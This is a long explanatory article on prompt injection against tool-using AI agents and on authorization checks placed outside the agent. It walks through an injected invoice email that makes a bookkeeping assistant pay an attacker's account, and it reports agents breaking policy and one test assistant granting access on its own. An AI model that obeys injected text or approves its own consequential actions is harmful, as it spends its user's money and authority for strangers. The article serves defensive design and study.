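# Prompt injection and the case for deciding an AI agent's permissions outside the agent

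## How agents act, how injected text steers them, and what authorization means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It might search a mailbox, edit a file, send a message or make a payment, using the accounts and permissions of the person it works for. Strangers write much of what an agent reads. In a prompt injection attack, somebody writes text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions, and the agent acts on them with its user's permissions. Engineers have known of the attack since 2022 and have no complete defense, so some have turned to the question of who or what should decide whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead. Computer scientists have studied that question for ordinary programs since the early 1970s, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

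### The agent loop

*Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines "agent" fairly narrowly. It distinguishes agents, in which the model itself chooses the next step and the tool for it, from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in code. An agent's design is still simple, as the model uses tools in a loop and reacts to their results.

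Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an AI bookkeeping assistant to pay this month's supplier invoices. The process then follows the five steps in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*.

1. The application, meaning the conventional program that surrounds the model, sends the model the owner's request together with a list of available tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description of its use and the arguments it takes.
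2. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the call is a search of the mailbox for invoices.
3. The application runs the search. The model has so far only produced text, and nothing outside the conversation happens until the application's code acts on that text.
4. The application sends the model everything so far, now with the text of the emails at the end.
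5. The model either writes a closing message or proposes another call. In this case it proposes a payment, with a supplier's name, an amount and an account number, and the application passes the payment to the bank.

The cycle repeats until no invoices are left. A mailbox search does little harm if it goes wrong, but a payment is a consequential action because it has effects outside the conversation and is hard to undo.

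The result of a tool call usually goes back to the model as a plain string, and the model will, in OpenAI's words, "interpret that string as needed". The same guide advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. Our assistant's application does not have the account numbers, because they are on the invoices, so the model copies them out of emails from people outside the firm.

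*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, takes the tool call as its unit of analysis because that is when a model's plan affects another system. One study it cites found 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. A growing share of those tools take actions.

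### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a joke phrase, which the model did. It did the same when Goodside put a long warning before the passage, saying that it might contain tricks and that the model must keep translating. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection" and explained that this was a security problem because developers were already building products that combined their own instructions and a stranger's text in a single prompt. Within days, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered any mention of remote work, and strangers got it to post threats against the president.

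In all of these cases the attacker typed directly into the product's input box. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves text where the model will read it while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced that idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and gave the first systematic account of it. They sorted the attacks by how the text arrives. An attacker can plant it in a web page or code repository for a search to pick up, email it, or trick a user into pasting it. An attacker can also hide it, for instance in an image. They also adapted older taxonomies of cyber threats to classify the possible harms, which include data theft, fraud, and text that spreads from one mailbox to the next like a computer worm.

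Greshake and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which at the time could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. The demonstrations were qualitative, so they showed that the attack was possible but not how often it succeeds. Greshake and colleagues also noticed that an attacker might not need to script the details, because a model given only a goal could work out steps towards it. They described an assistant that reads email, has access to personal data and sends messages as a scenario that "could be possible". Such assistants are now ordinary products. At a security conference in 2026, the researcher Ariel Fogel pointed out that a successful injection once produced a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions (Infosecurity Magazine,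 *Infosecurity Europe*, 2026).

Suppose an attacker wrote one of the emails that the bookkeeping assistant reads this month. It looks like a note about a real supplier's invoice, but it contains text telling whoever processes the invoice to pay into a different bank account. The assistant then proposes a payment with the right supplier's name and amount but the attacker's account number. The owner never asked for that payment. The assistant is now a manipulated agent, which is an agent that proposes an action outside its user's task because of something it read. The email is untrusted content, meaning text that neither the user nor the system's operator wrote or vouched for.

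### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up a customer by inserting the visitor's input into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can end the intended command early and add another, such as one that deletes the customer table. The database receives a single string, with nothing to mark which part the programmer wrote.

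Parameterized queries prevent this attack. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the name, and the program passes the name to the database separately. Because the structure of the command no longer depends on what the visitor typed, the database treats the name as a value and never as a command, whatever characters it contains.

Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had two such slots and that text in the data slot could still take control of the model. Four days after naming the attack, Willison published *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), writing that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he had added a note to his first post calling the two-slot solution extremely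 difficult, if not impossible, on the architecture of current models.

The obstacle is how a language model takes in text. It receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one from those before it. The operator's standing instructions, the owner's request and the emails from the mailbox all enter that one sequence. So do the tool descriptions, which OpenAI inserts into the system message, the part of the prompt that carries the operator's instructions. A developer can put labels around the emails to mark them as data, but the labels are tokens too. The model may have learned to give less weight to commands inside them, but that is only a tendency, unlike the rule a database follows.

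In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that designers should assume an attacker can coerce the model into using any tool it has, and ask what the worst outcome would be. He is a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, and he wrote the post in December 2025 because he kept meeting security professionals who assumed that the two attacks were alike. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. He grants that developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to rank instructions above data, marking the data more clearly or trying to detect attacks. But in his view these techniques impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody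 will ever fully fix the vulnerability. This is an engineer's judgement, separate from attempts to prove that models cannot keep instructions and data apart.

### Three older ideas from computer security

David C suggests a different ancestor for prompt injection, the confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story about a compiler (a program that translates code) at a company selling time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. When a user named the company's billing file as the destination for some optional output, the compiler used that permission to overwrite the bills. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters" because it held authority from both the user and the company and had no way to keep the two apart.

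The bookkeeping assistant is in a similar position. The attacker can send email but cannot make payments from the firm's account, while the assistant can make payments and takes the account number from the attacker. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which an agent acts on untrusted content with the human user's authority.

Hardy could fix his confused deputy, a compiler, by using capabilities. A capability is a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so a user who supplies only a file's name grants no permission. The compiler's confusion came through one known input, the name of an output file. But any sentence in any email can confuse a language model, which is why David C calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and expects designers to reduce the damage, since they cannot remove the confusion.

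A way of limiting what a program can do without trusting it is older still. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel convened by the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access and proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson judged that a commercial operating system of the day failed the size requirement because nobody could examine all of its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

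Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, two of which come up often in writing about agents. Least privilege means that every program and user works with the smallest set of permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks authority for every access to every object, and that designers are suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. For the bookkeeping assistant, least privilege would rule out a tool that empties the savings account, and complete mediation would require the system to check authority for each invoice separately.

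### Authentication, authority and authorization

Three words that sound alike name different things here, and the payment to the attacker's account separates them rather well.

Authentication establishes who is making a request. When the assistant's payment request reaches the bank, the bank checks the firm's credentials. The check succeeds because the request does come from the firm's own software, so better passwords would not change the outcome.

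Authority is what the user or operator has permitted the agent to do, not what it is technically able to do. The assistant's credentials may let it pay any account in the country, although the owner permitted it only to pay what the firm owes its suppliers this month. This gap between ability and authority lets a manipulated agent do harm. Least privilege narrows the gap but seldom closes it, since an assistant that pays invoices must be able to make payments.

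An authorization decision is a ruling on whether one tool call may take effect, and a policy is the set of rules behind that ruling. Saltzer and Schroeder use "authorize" to mean granting a person or program access. Granting access in advance largely works for conventional software, because the programmer has already settled what the program will do. Nobody knows in advance which calls an agent will propose, so Surapani and colleagues argue for a decision on each action. They note that an agent may hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a specific request.

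Making the decision and carrying it out are also separate jobs. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who both checks the visitor's claim and controls the door. Agent systems often split these jobs. The enforcement point is where a call either stops or goes through. Every agent loop has a natural place for one, because the model only proposes calls and the application executes them, and some products work at that point. The decision can be made elsewhere, by a fixed rule, a second model, a person who clicks "approve", or the agent itself.

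The bare loop at the start of the example has neither a policy nor a check, so the application pays whatever account the model names. Suppose the owner adds an instruction that the assistant must pay only accounts on the supplier list. This is a policy, but it is applied only by the model, which has just read the attacker's email. Suppose instead that the application holds every payment and asks the same model whether it is legitimate. The code now includes a check, but the manipulated model decides whether the payment passes.

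## The argument that a manipulable agent should not approve its own actions

If the manipulated bookkeeping assistant both proposes a payment and rules that it is legitimate, the attacker has to fool it only once. Several people who design access controls for agents conclude that the agent should not make that ruling. Oracle, which sells cloud services and is promoting its own prototype, states the rule as "an agent never approves its own action". In October 2026 the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten principles for agent identity systems, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try.

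### The premises

The argument has five premises, the fourth of which follows from the first three, and a conclusion.

1. To do its job, the agent reads untrusted content.
2. Untrusted content can change what the agent concludes.
3. When the agent checks whether it may take an action, the result of that check is one of its conclusions.
4. So one successful injection can change both the action and the result of the check.
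5. An authorization decision has to hold up when the agent is manipulated, since that is when the decision matters most.

Conclusion: the agent should not decide whether its own consequential actions may go ahead.

The first premise is hard to avoid, because an assistant that never opens the firm's email cannot pay the invoices in it. Four years of attacks support the second. The third is less obvious, because people and language models both catch some of their own mistakes by checking again. But when the model checks its own action, it uses the same weights and normally the same sequence of tokens, which still includes the attacker's email. A developer could instead show the proposed payment to a fresh copy of the model that never sees the email. That copy is a separate judge with separate inputs, so the argument in this form does not apply to it.

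The fourth premise is only that one injection *can* defeat both the agent's payment decision and its self-check. If injections that produced a bad payment seldom got it past the check, a self-check would be a decent safeguard and the conclusion would seem somewhat too strong. The argument therefore depends largely on how often the two fail together.

Another reason Oracle gives is that language models are unpredictable and may answer the same question differently on two occasions. This reason seems weaker, because a manipulable model should not approve its own actions whether or not its output is random. A developer could make a model return the same output for the same input every time, but an attacker's email that manipulated the model once would then manipulate it every time.

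### How much a check reduces harm

A simple model separates the two things that have to go wrong:

harm = (chance the agent is manipulated) × (chance the check passes, given manipulation)

Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of injection attempts manipulate the agent, and that a manipulated agent approves its own harmful action 90% of the time. Then 180 of every 1,000 attempts end in a harmful action (0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18). If the developer replaces the self-check with an outside policy that allows only 5% of a manipulated agent's harmful actions, that number falls to 10 (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01), even though the agent is just as easy to manipulate. To get the same result with the self-check, the developer would have to cut the manipulation rate from 20% to about 1.1%.

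The formula uses the probability that the self-check fails given manipulation, so a test on an unmanipulated agent cannot supply it. Suppose a developer tests the self-check by showing the assistant 100 fraudulent payments, each in a clean conversation, and the assistant rejects 95 of them. The developer cannot put 0.05 into the formula and conclude that the self-check is as good as the outside policy, because nobody had manipulated the agent in those conversations. In an attack, the check runs only after the attacker's text has already manipulated the model, and the same text may well do so again. The two failures have a common cause, so the developer cannot measure them separately and multiply their probabilities.

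The model counts harmful actions but not the size of each loss. It also leaves out the legitimate work that a check blocks, so a policy that refuses every payment gets a perfect score even though suppliers go unpaid. The 5% can also change, because an attacker who learns a policy's rules can ask for things they allow.

### Asking an agent whether it has permission

Some evidence suggests why a manipulated agent might pass its own check. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) looked inside language models for a sign that an agent registers its own action as unauthorized. They wrote matched pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, such as a line in a policy or the status of a ticket, and that fact decided whether the agent was allowed to take a risky action. They then trained a linear readout, a weighted sum of the numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next, to score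 each tool call after the model has finished reasoning and before it writes the call. Actions that look unauthorized get higher scores.

On new tasks of this kind, when an agent had read the deciding fact and broken the rule anyway, the readout of its internal state flagged the violation 84% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. It also flagged 7% to 14% of the same actions when they were authorized.

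Fayyazi and colleagues next applied the unchanged readout to AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks that use mock tools for an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It also has 35 attacker goals, which it plants in the results of tool calls. The researchers used its standard attack, an instruction signed in the user's name. The agents were gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-26B, two fairly small models. Their weights are public, which this kind of measurement requires.

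At a threshold chosen so that it would fire on 10% of ordinary calls, the readout fired on 7% of the injected calls that gpt-oss made and 9% of those that Gemma-4 made. So although the readout catches most knowing violations, it was no more likely to fire on a call prompted by an attacker's instruction than on an ordinary one.

When Fayyazi and colleagues compared calls to the same tool, the agents' internal estimate that a call was authorized tended to be higher when the instruction came from an attacker. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen injected call scores as more unauthorized than a randomly chosen ordinary call. The values were 0.28 for gpt-oss and 0.23 for Gemma-4, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

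The evidence for this rise is weaker than the evidence for the missing alarm. The team first noticed the rise on gpt-oss, and a preregistered test on Gemma-4 found a change in the same direction that was not statistically significant. With all tools pooled, the AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.60, close to the 0.5 that would mean no difference. Each comparison used fewer than 90 injected calls.

In their written reasoning, the agents treated the injected text as the user's own instruction, and gpt-oss mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of its injected calls. When told to disregard instructions inside tool results, Gemma-4 mostly complied, and 8% of attacks on it succeeded. gpt-oss ignored the warning, and 26% of attacks on it succeeded.

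If the owner's software asked the manipulated bookkeeping assistant whether it had permission to pay the new account, the assistant would probably answer yes, and the answer would be sincere. Honesty training or a lie detector would not help much, because the model is reporting its estimate correctly and the attacker has changed the estimate. Fayyazi and colleagues did not ask their agents this question, so the 90% in the illustration does not come from their study, and a direct question might bring out doubts that the models did not volunteer. An instruction signed in the user's name is also the kind of attack most likely to be mistaken for the user's own words. Larger models or cruder attacks could give different results.

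The study also contains evidence that a manipulated agent's internal state can be useful, contrary to the most sweeping version of the argument. After the team retrained the readout on labelled calls from 29 of the AgentDojo tasks, it flagged 88% of injected calls for Gemma-4 and 89% for gpt-oss, at the same rate of false alarms. So the internal state differs when a model follows an injection, although the difference does not show up as doubt about permission.

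They then used this retrained readout on the 68 remaining tasks and steered the model away from any call the readout flagged. Successful attacks fell from 11.7% to 5.7% on Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% on gpt-oss, with almost no loss on legitimate tasks. The reduction is useful, but in the banking tasks 35% of attacks on gpt-oss still succeeded, down from 64%. The readout is also a monitor, built by other people and trained on examples of attacks, and it does not rely on the agent's own answer. Nobody has yet tested this readout against a model trained to evade it.

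Another of their experiments, which involved no attacker, suggests that agents respond to a ruling from outside. The team used records from a simulated airline help desk in which other agents had broken the airline's rules, for instance by cancelling a ticket that did not qualify. They stopped each record just before the forbidden change and let a new model continue. At 99 such points, gpt-oss made the forbidden change 40% of the time and Gemma-4 15% of the time. When the record also contained a query to an authorization tool and its truthful reply that the rules did not allow the change, neither model made it. The models had mostly failed to identify the change as forbidden until then. An agent that has just accepted an attacker's instruction as its user's might not comply with such a reply.

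### What an outside check must ignore

Moving the check outside the agent helps only if, for the same proposed call, changing the untrusted text cannot change the ruling. For example, the ruling on a payment of £4,000 to a particular account should be the same whether the email behind it is polite, urgent or signed in the owner's name. The ruling can depend on the account number, even if the email supplied it, because the number is part of the call, but it should not depend on untrusted text outside the call.

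The same check stops an agent that exceeds its authority when no attacker is present. *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, published by Biometric Update, describes a test assistant that tried to grant access itself after hearing that there was a deadline and that the dashboard's owner was absent. Vivek Vuppala, the product manager who tells the story, wants the receiving application to refuse such a call no matter what led the agent to make it, whether time pressure, a deceptive file or its own reasoning.

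Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a design that builds the condition into the inputs of the decision. Fatmi works for a company of the same name, so he too has a stake in the idea. The design divides an action into three stages:

- **Proposal.** The agent asks for something, and the system treats the request as untrusted.
- **Authorization.** A separate component answers permit, deny or defer, where defer can mean waiting for a person's approval.
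- **Execution.** The tool runs only if the answer was permit.

Fatmi writes the authorization stage as a function, B(A, P, S), where A is the proposed action in a standard form, P is the policy, and S is the state of the system, such as budgets, counters and earlier approvals. The same inputs always produce the same decision. Before the decision, software extracts the parts of the request that matter for execution (who is acting, on what, with which operation and parameters) and discards the agent's justification, its chain of thought and the prompt.

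Fatmi's example is a request to deploy a payments service to production, written once as an English sentence and twice as tool calls with different labels. All three reduce to the same standard form, so an attacker gains nothing by having the agent reword a request that the policy denies. The tool also requires a signed permit tied to that exact action. If the authorization component crashes or times out, the request is denied or deferred.

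In tests of a prototype on one workstation, 10,000 repetitions all produced the same identifier, and none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly without a permit succeeded. Fatmi used synthetic requests, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would handle attacks on a working agent. The step that turns free text into a standard form may also be a weakness. A fixed program can rearrange the fields of a tool call, but understanding an arbitrary English sentence is much harder for it. If a developer used a language model for that step, untrusted text could again influence the ruling.

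A fixed rule can fail the condition too. Suppose the firm's policy is to pay whenever the account number in the call matches the one on the invoice. That rule is predictable, but it approves the attacker's payment because the attacker wrote the invoice. If the rule instead compares the account number with a supplier list that only the owner can edit, the text of the email does not affect the check.

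Oracle's prototype records the user's request in a form that neither the agent nor anyone else can change, then compares each action with that request and, separately, with company policy. In Oracle's example, a user who can both read and delete files asks to see this month's sales report. If the agent tries to read the report, the action passes both checks. If it tries to delete the report, the first check blocks it because the user did not ask for a deletion, even though the user has permission to delete the file. An attempt to read another team's private report might pass the first check because it resembles what the user asked for, but the policy check blocks it. The example is a demonstration with no attack figures behind it, but it shows how an agent can have less authority than the person it works for.

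### Separation of duties

Accountants worked out a similar rule for people, called separation of duties. In April 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that research on computer security had concentrated on the military's need for secrecy. Businesses cared at least as much about integrity, which means keeping records correct and preventing improper changes to them. Clark and Wilson proposed building bookkeeping methods, including separation of duties, into software.

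The standard example, in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989), is a company buying goods. One employee requests the purchase, another issues the order, a third receives the goods and a fourth authorizes the payment. The separation can also apply to each transaction, so a clerk may prepare some payments and approve others but never approve one he prepared. Clark and Wilson added that users may perform only the operations they are explicitly authorized to perform, and that only a security officer may change those authorizations. Without this last rule, a clerk who lacked the power to approve payments could give it to himself.

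Duties are usually separated so that fraud requires two dishonest people. That reason applies less well to the bookkeeping assistant, which is deceived and has no plan to steal. But separation also protects against deception if the people involved look at different things. A forged invoice may fool the employee who pays it, while an employee in the warehouse knows that no goods arrived. The second employee would add little protection if both saw only the invoice. For an agent, then, the information the approver reads matters at least as much as the choice of approver.

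Katzke and Ruthberg's report also describes software as highly predictable, because designers program it in advance, and people as not particularly predictable. Clark and Wilson could therefore use programs to constrain what people did. An AI agent is software without that predictability, so in their scheme it would make more sense to treat it as a clerk than as one of the programs that constrain clerks.

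### Limits of the argument

An outside check limits the consequences of manipulation but does not prevent it. In the illustrative figures, one attempt in five manipulates the agent under either kind of check. Even if a check blocks the payment, the assistant may leave the genuine invoice unpaid. It may also tell the owner that the supplier has changed banks, and the owner may then make the transfer themselves.

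The argument also does not cover harm that an agent can do within the authority it already has. If the policy allows any payment to a listed supplier, an attacker can try to make the agent pay one of them money that the firm does not owe. Fatmi explicitly excludes the correctness of an agent's intentions from the scope of his design because, he argues, judging them would make the system unpredictable. How much of the problem this leaves unsolved depends on how closely a rule can match what the user wanted.

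The premises don't establish who or what should decide instead. It could be a fixed rule, a second model or a person, and each can fail in its own way when the agent is manipulated. One could also accept the premises and still reject an outside check for some actions, because it blocks too much useful work for the harm it prevents. That objection is stronger for a mailbox search than for a bank transfer, so the conclusion covers only consequential actions.

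The agent's own caution is still useful. A model that recognizes and ignores an injected instruction lowers the chance of manipulation, which helps any later check. Biometric Update quotes NIST as saying that "guardrails alone are insufficient", which implies that they can still be part of the defense. To stop a confused deputy, NIST would combine delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. It acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all of its principles.

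## How fixed rules outside the agent decide

A fixed rule is a test that an ordinary program applies to each proposed action, with no language model involved in the ruling. The owner of the firm could write one for payments in a few lines:

```
allow pay(payee, account, amount) when
    payee is in the supplier register
    and account = the account registered for that payee
    and amount is at most £5,000
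otherwise refuse
```

Suppose the register lists a supplier called Harlow Paper with an account ending in 0442, and the manipulated assistant proposes to pay Harlow Paper £4,000 at an account ending in 7731. The payee and amount pass, but the account doesn't match the register, so the program refuses the payment however the email is worded. Under the last line of the policy, the program also refuses any call the owner did not think of, which security engineers call default deny.

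Researchers and companies have built several systems around such rules. The systems differ mostly in whether a rule can depend only on the call itself or also on where each value came from and what events led up to the call. Some designers also limit what the agent's credentials allow, so that the bank would refuse the payment even if the firm's own software let it through.

### Rules on a call's name and arguments

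Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system of that name whose rules use only the name of the tool and the arguments of the call. Each rule either allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern, but it concerns one argument at a time. The owner's policy relates two arguments, the payee and the account, so in Progent it would become one rule per supplier:

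```
allow pay when payee = "Harlow Paper"
          and account = "...0442"
          and amount <= 5000
```

When the assistant proposes a payment, Progent does the following:

1. It picks out the rules for the payment tool and puts the ones that forbid ahead of the ones that allow.
2. It fills in the actual payee, account and amount, and the first rule whose conditions all hold settles the matter.
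3. If no rule's conditions hold, it blocks the call.
4. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or send the agent an error message with the reason. Shi and colleagues use the message by default, so the assistant can carry on with the other invoices.

A policy that suits one task may be too loose or too tight for the next, so Progent lets the rules change while the agent works. A language model normally drafts the changes. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a logical formula can ever be true, then compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect at once. If it allows even one more call, it needs approval. Removing suppliers who sent no invoice this month would go through automatically, but adding the account ending in 7731 would need approval. The user chooses how approval works, and one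 setting approves everything, which removes this protection.

An organization can also write generic rules that apply to every task. Progent checks these first, and a task's own rules cannot allow a call that a generic rule forbids. If no generic rule matches a call, the task's rules determine whether it is allowed. Shi and colleagues state in a formula that the combined policy never allows more than the generic rules do, but the procedure they print does not guarantee this. An organization that wants a firm limit has to explicitly forbid everything beyond it.

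Progent is easy to add to an existing agent because it sits between the agent and its tools as a library or a proxy server. Its scope excludes attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product among several valid choices. It also excludes attacks on the text the agent writes to its user.

### A ceiling set by the owner of the data

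Suppose the firm rents the assistant from a software company. Both have a reason to write rules, since the firm owns the money and the software company knows what the assistant is for. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a design called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. The owner of the data writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do, and the agent's builder writes a second policy that can only reduce those permissions. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues work at Redpanda Data, which uses a fuller version of the system in production.

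Every call starts out refused, and only a rule in the owner's policy can make it eligible. If the firm allows payments of up to £5,000 and the software company sets a limit of £1,000 for this assistant, the limit is £1,000. If the software company writes £50,000 instead, the limit is still £5,000. The agent's credential is a further outer bound, so a call takes effect only if it falls within all three:

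permitted calls ⊆ owner's policy ∩ builder's policy ∩ credential

Progent checks a call against the task's rules if no generic rule mentions it, whereas here a call that the owner's policy doesn't mention stays refused. Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the order of the rules makes no difference and adding a restriction never gives an agent more permissions.

The system handles a call in five steps:

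1. The platform attaches the agent's identity to the call, separately from the arguments that the agent writes. An agent without a policy of its own gets the owner's full ceiling, so an assistant that could hide its identity would raise its limit from £1,000 to £5,000.
2. A component called a connector translates the call into terms the policy uses, such as the action, the record and its fields.
3. A gate answers permit, deny or defer. It can consider the values of arguments and outside facts such as the time of day. A deferred call waits for a decision from outside the agent and lapses into a refusal if none arrives.
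4. Before a permitted call goes out, the system can narrow it, for instance by limiting a search to 20 records.
5. When the answer comes back, the system can remove records and fields or mask values before the model reads them.

Progent has no equivalent of the last step, which removes fields from a result before the assistant receives it. For example, if the assistant looks up Harlow Paper in the accounting system, the boundary can return the unpaid balance and leave out the director's home address. A manipulated assistant can't copy an address it never received into an email, and an attacker can't manipulate the assistant with text hidden in a removed field.

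The connector has to describe each tool's data accurately, which takes work. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular Model Context Protocol servers declared the structure of their output. For the rest, somebody has to write that description and keep it up to date, and the policy doesn't cover any field missing from the description. An agent may also infer something from a filtered result, such as how many rows came back.

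The company has released a simplified prototype, a web proxy, and tested it against imitations of the business systems Jira and ServiceNow. The prototype can hold a deferred payment but cannot send it after somebody approves it. Millstone and colleagues say the production version can, but all their measurements come from the prototype.

### Tracking where each value came from

The payment policy works because the firm keeps a register of accounts, but many actions have no such list to check against. If the owner asks the assistant to send a quotation to "whoever asked for one this week", nobody has approved the recipients beforehand. A rule can instead check provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and who could have influenced it.

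The idea goes back to Kenneth Biba's integrity model from the mid-1970s, which gives every program and piece of data a level of trustworthiness. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the model to agents with two rules. An agent that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and an agent cannot write, or authorize an action, above its level. Both rules are needed because the first lowers the agent's level when it reads less trustworthy data, and the second uses that lower level to block the harmful action.

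Biba's rules make the bookkeeping assistant safe but useless. The assistant starts at the owner's level, drops to a lower one when it opens the first email, and can then no longer pay anyone, including Harlow Paper. For the assistant to get any work done, a designer has to keep the part of the system that chooses actions from reading the emails.

In 2023, Willison proposed doing this by splitting the agent between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted content, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, adds provenance tracking to this split. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

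The privileged model receives only the owner's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoices, the plan might amount to this:

```
emails = search_mailbox("invoices this month")
for email in emails:
    bill = quarantined_model("supplier, account, amount", email)
    pay(bill.supplier, bill.account, bill.amount)
```

A conventional software interpreter then runs the plan line by line. The attacker's email reaches only the quarantined model, so it cannot add a step such as forwarding the mailbox to a stranger. However, the split between the two models does not protect the values used in each step. The email can still make the quarantined model return the account ending in 7731, and the plan would pass that number to the payment tool.

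CaMeL therefore attaches tags to every value, recording its sources and who may read it. Just before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues describe a payment rule under which neither the recipient nor the amount may come from a tainted source, meaning one an attacker could have influenced.

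That rule stops the attacker, but it also blocks payments to every genuine supplier, because the account and the amount on an invoice both come from outside the firm. Having the plan look up the account in the register is not enough to fix this, because the plan would take the supplier's name from an email, and a value computed from untrusted input normally inherits the untrusted tag. The owner needs an exception that accepts an account from any source if it matches the register, and an amount from an invoice if it is under the limit. CaMeL allows this because its policies are ordinary Python functions. But for paying invoices, provenance then depends on the same register as the five-line policy. Provenance has a greater advantage over that policy for tasks without a register, and for stopping confidential data from reaching the wrong people.

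CaMeL's plan also cannot depend on what the tools return. It cannot handle a request to do whatever is on a colleague's to-do list, because the privileged model would have to read the list before planning. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe FIDES, a more flexible system they built at Microsoft. It keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time.

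FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and anything derived from two sources is open only to people on both lists. If the owner and the accountant may read one file and the accountant and the auditor may read another, only the accountant may read a summary of both:

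{owner, accountant} ∩ {accountant, auditor} = {accountant}

The invoices would then go through FIDES as follows:

1. The mailbox search returns emails with the untrusted label. The planning model has so far read only trusted text, so FIDES stores the emails in a variable and shows the model just the variable's name.
2. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool unread, or ask a quarantined model a question about its contents. It fixes the form of the answer beforehand, for example yes or no.
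3. The answer goes into a new variable, with a label that also records its form. A policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text, because an attacker cannot fit an account number or a new instruction into one bit.
4. Before a payment, FIDES checks whether the model decided on it while its own context was still trusted, and whether the arguments that need to be trusted are. The account number from the email is untrusted text, so FIDES refuses the payment.

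For a tool that sends information out, a policy can instead require that every recipient is allowed to read what the agent sends. This test limits leaks even when an attacker has influenced the decision to send.

Treating short answers leniently needs care, because an answer's length is a poor guide to the harm it can do. One bit can't carry an account number, but if the question is "Is this invoice genuine?" and a yes releases the money, an attacker needs to control only that bit. The developer therefore has to judge what each answer will be used for.

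The planning model in FIDES can also open a variable and read the emails itself. Its context then becomes untrusted, and every later payment fails the check, just as Biba's rules require. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who also work mostly at Microsoft, added a way for the agent to ask a person to vouch for data before reading it. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the person answers one question instead of approving ten actions. But if the person vouches for the attacker's email, its contents become trusted, including the account number.

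Information can leak even when the labels are correct. FIDES controls data that moves directly from one place to another, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may learn something from the order of the calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because blocking it would rule out most of what an agent does after it reads anything confidential.

### Rules about earlier events

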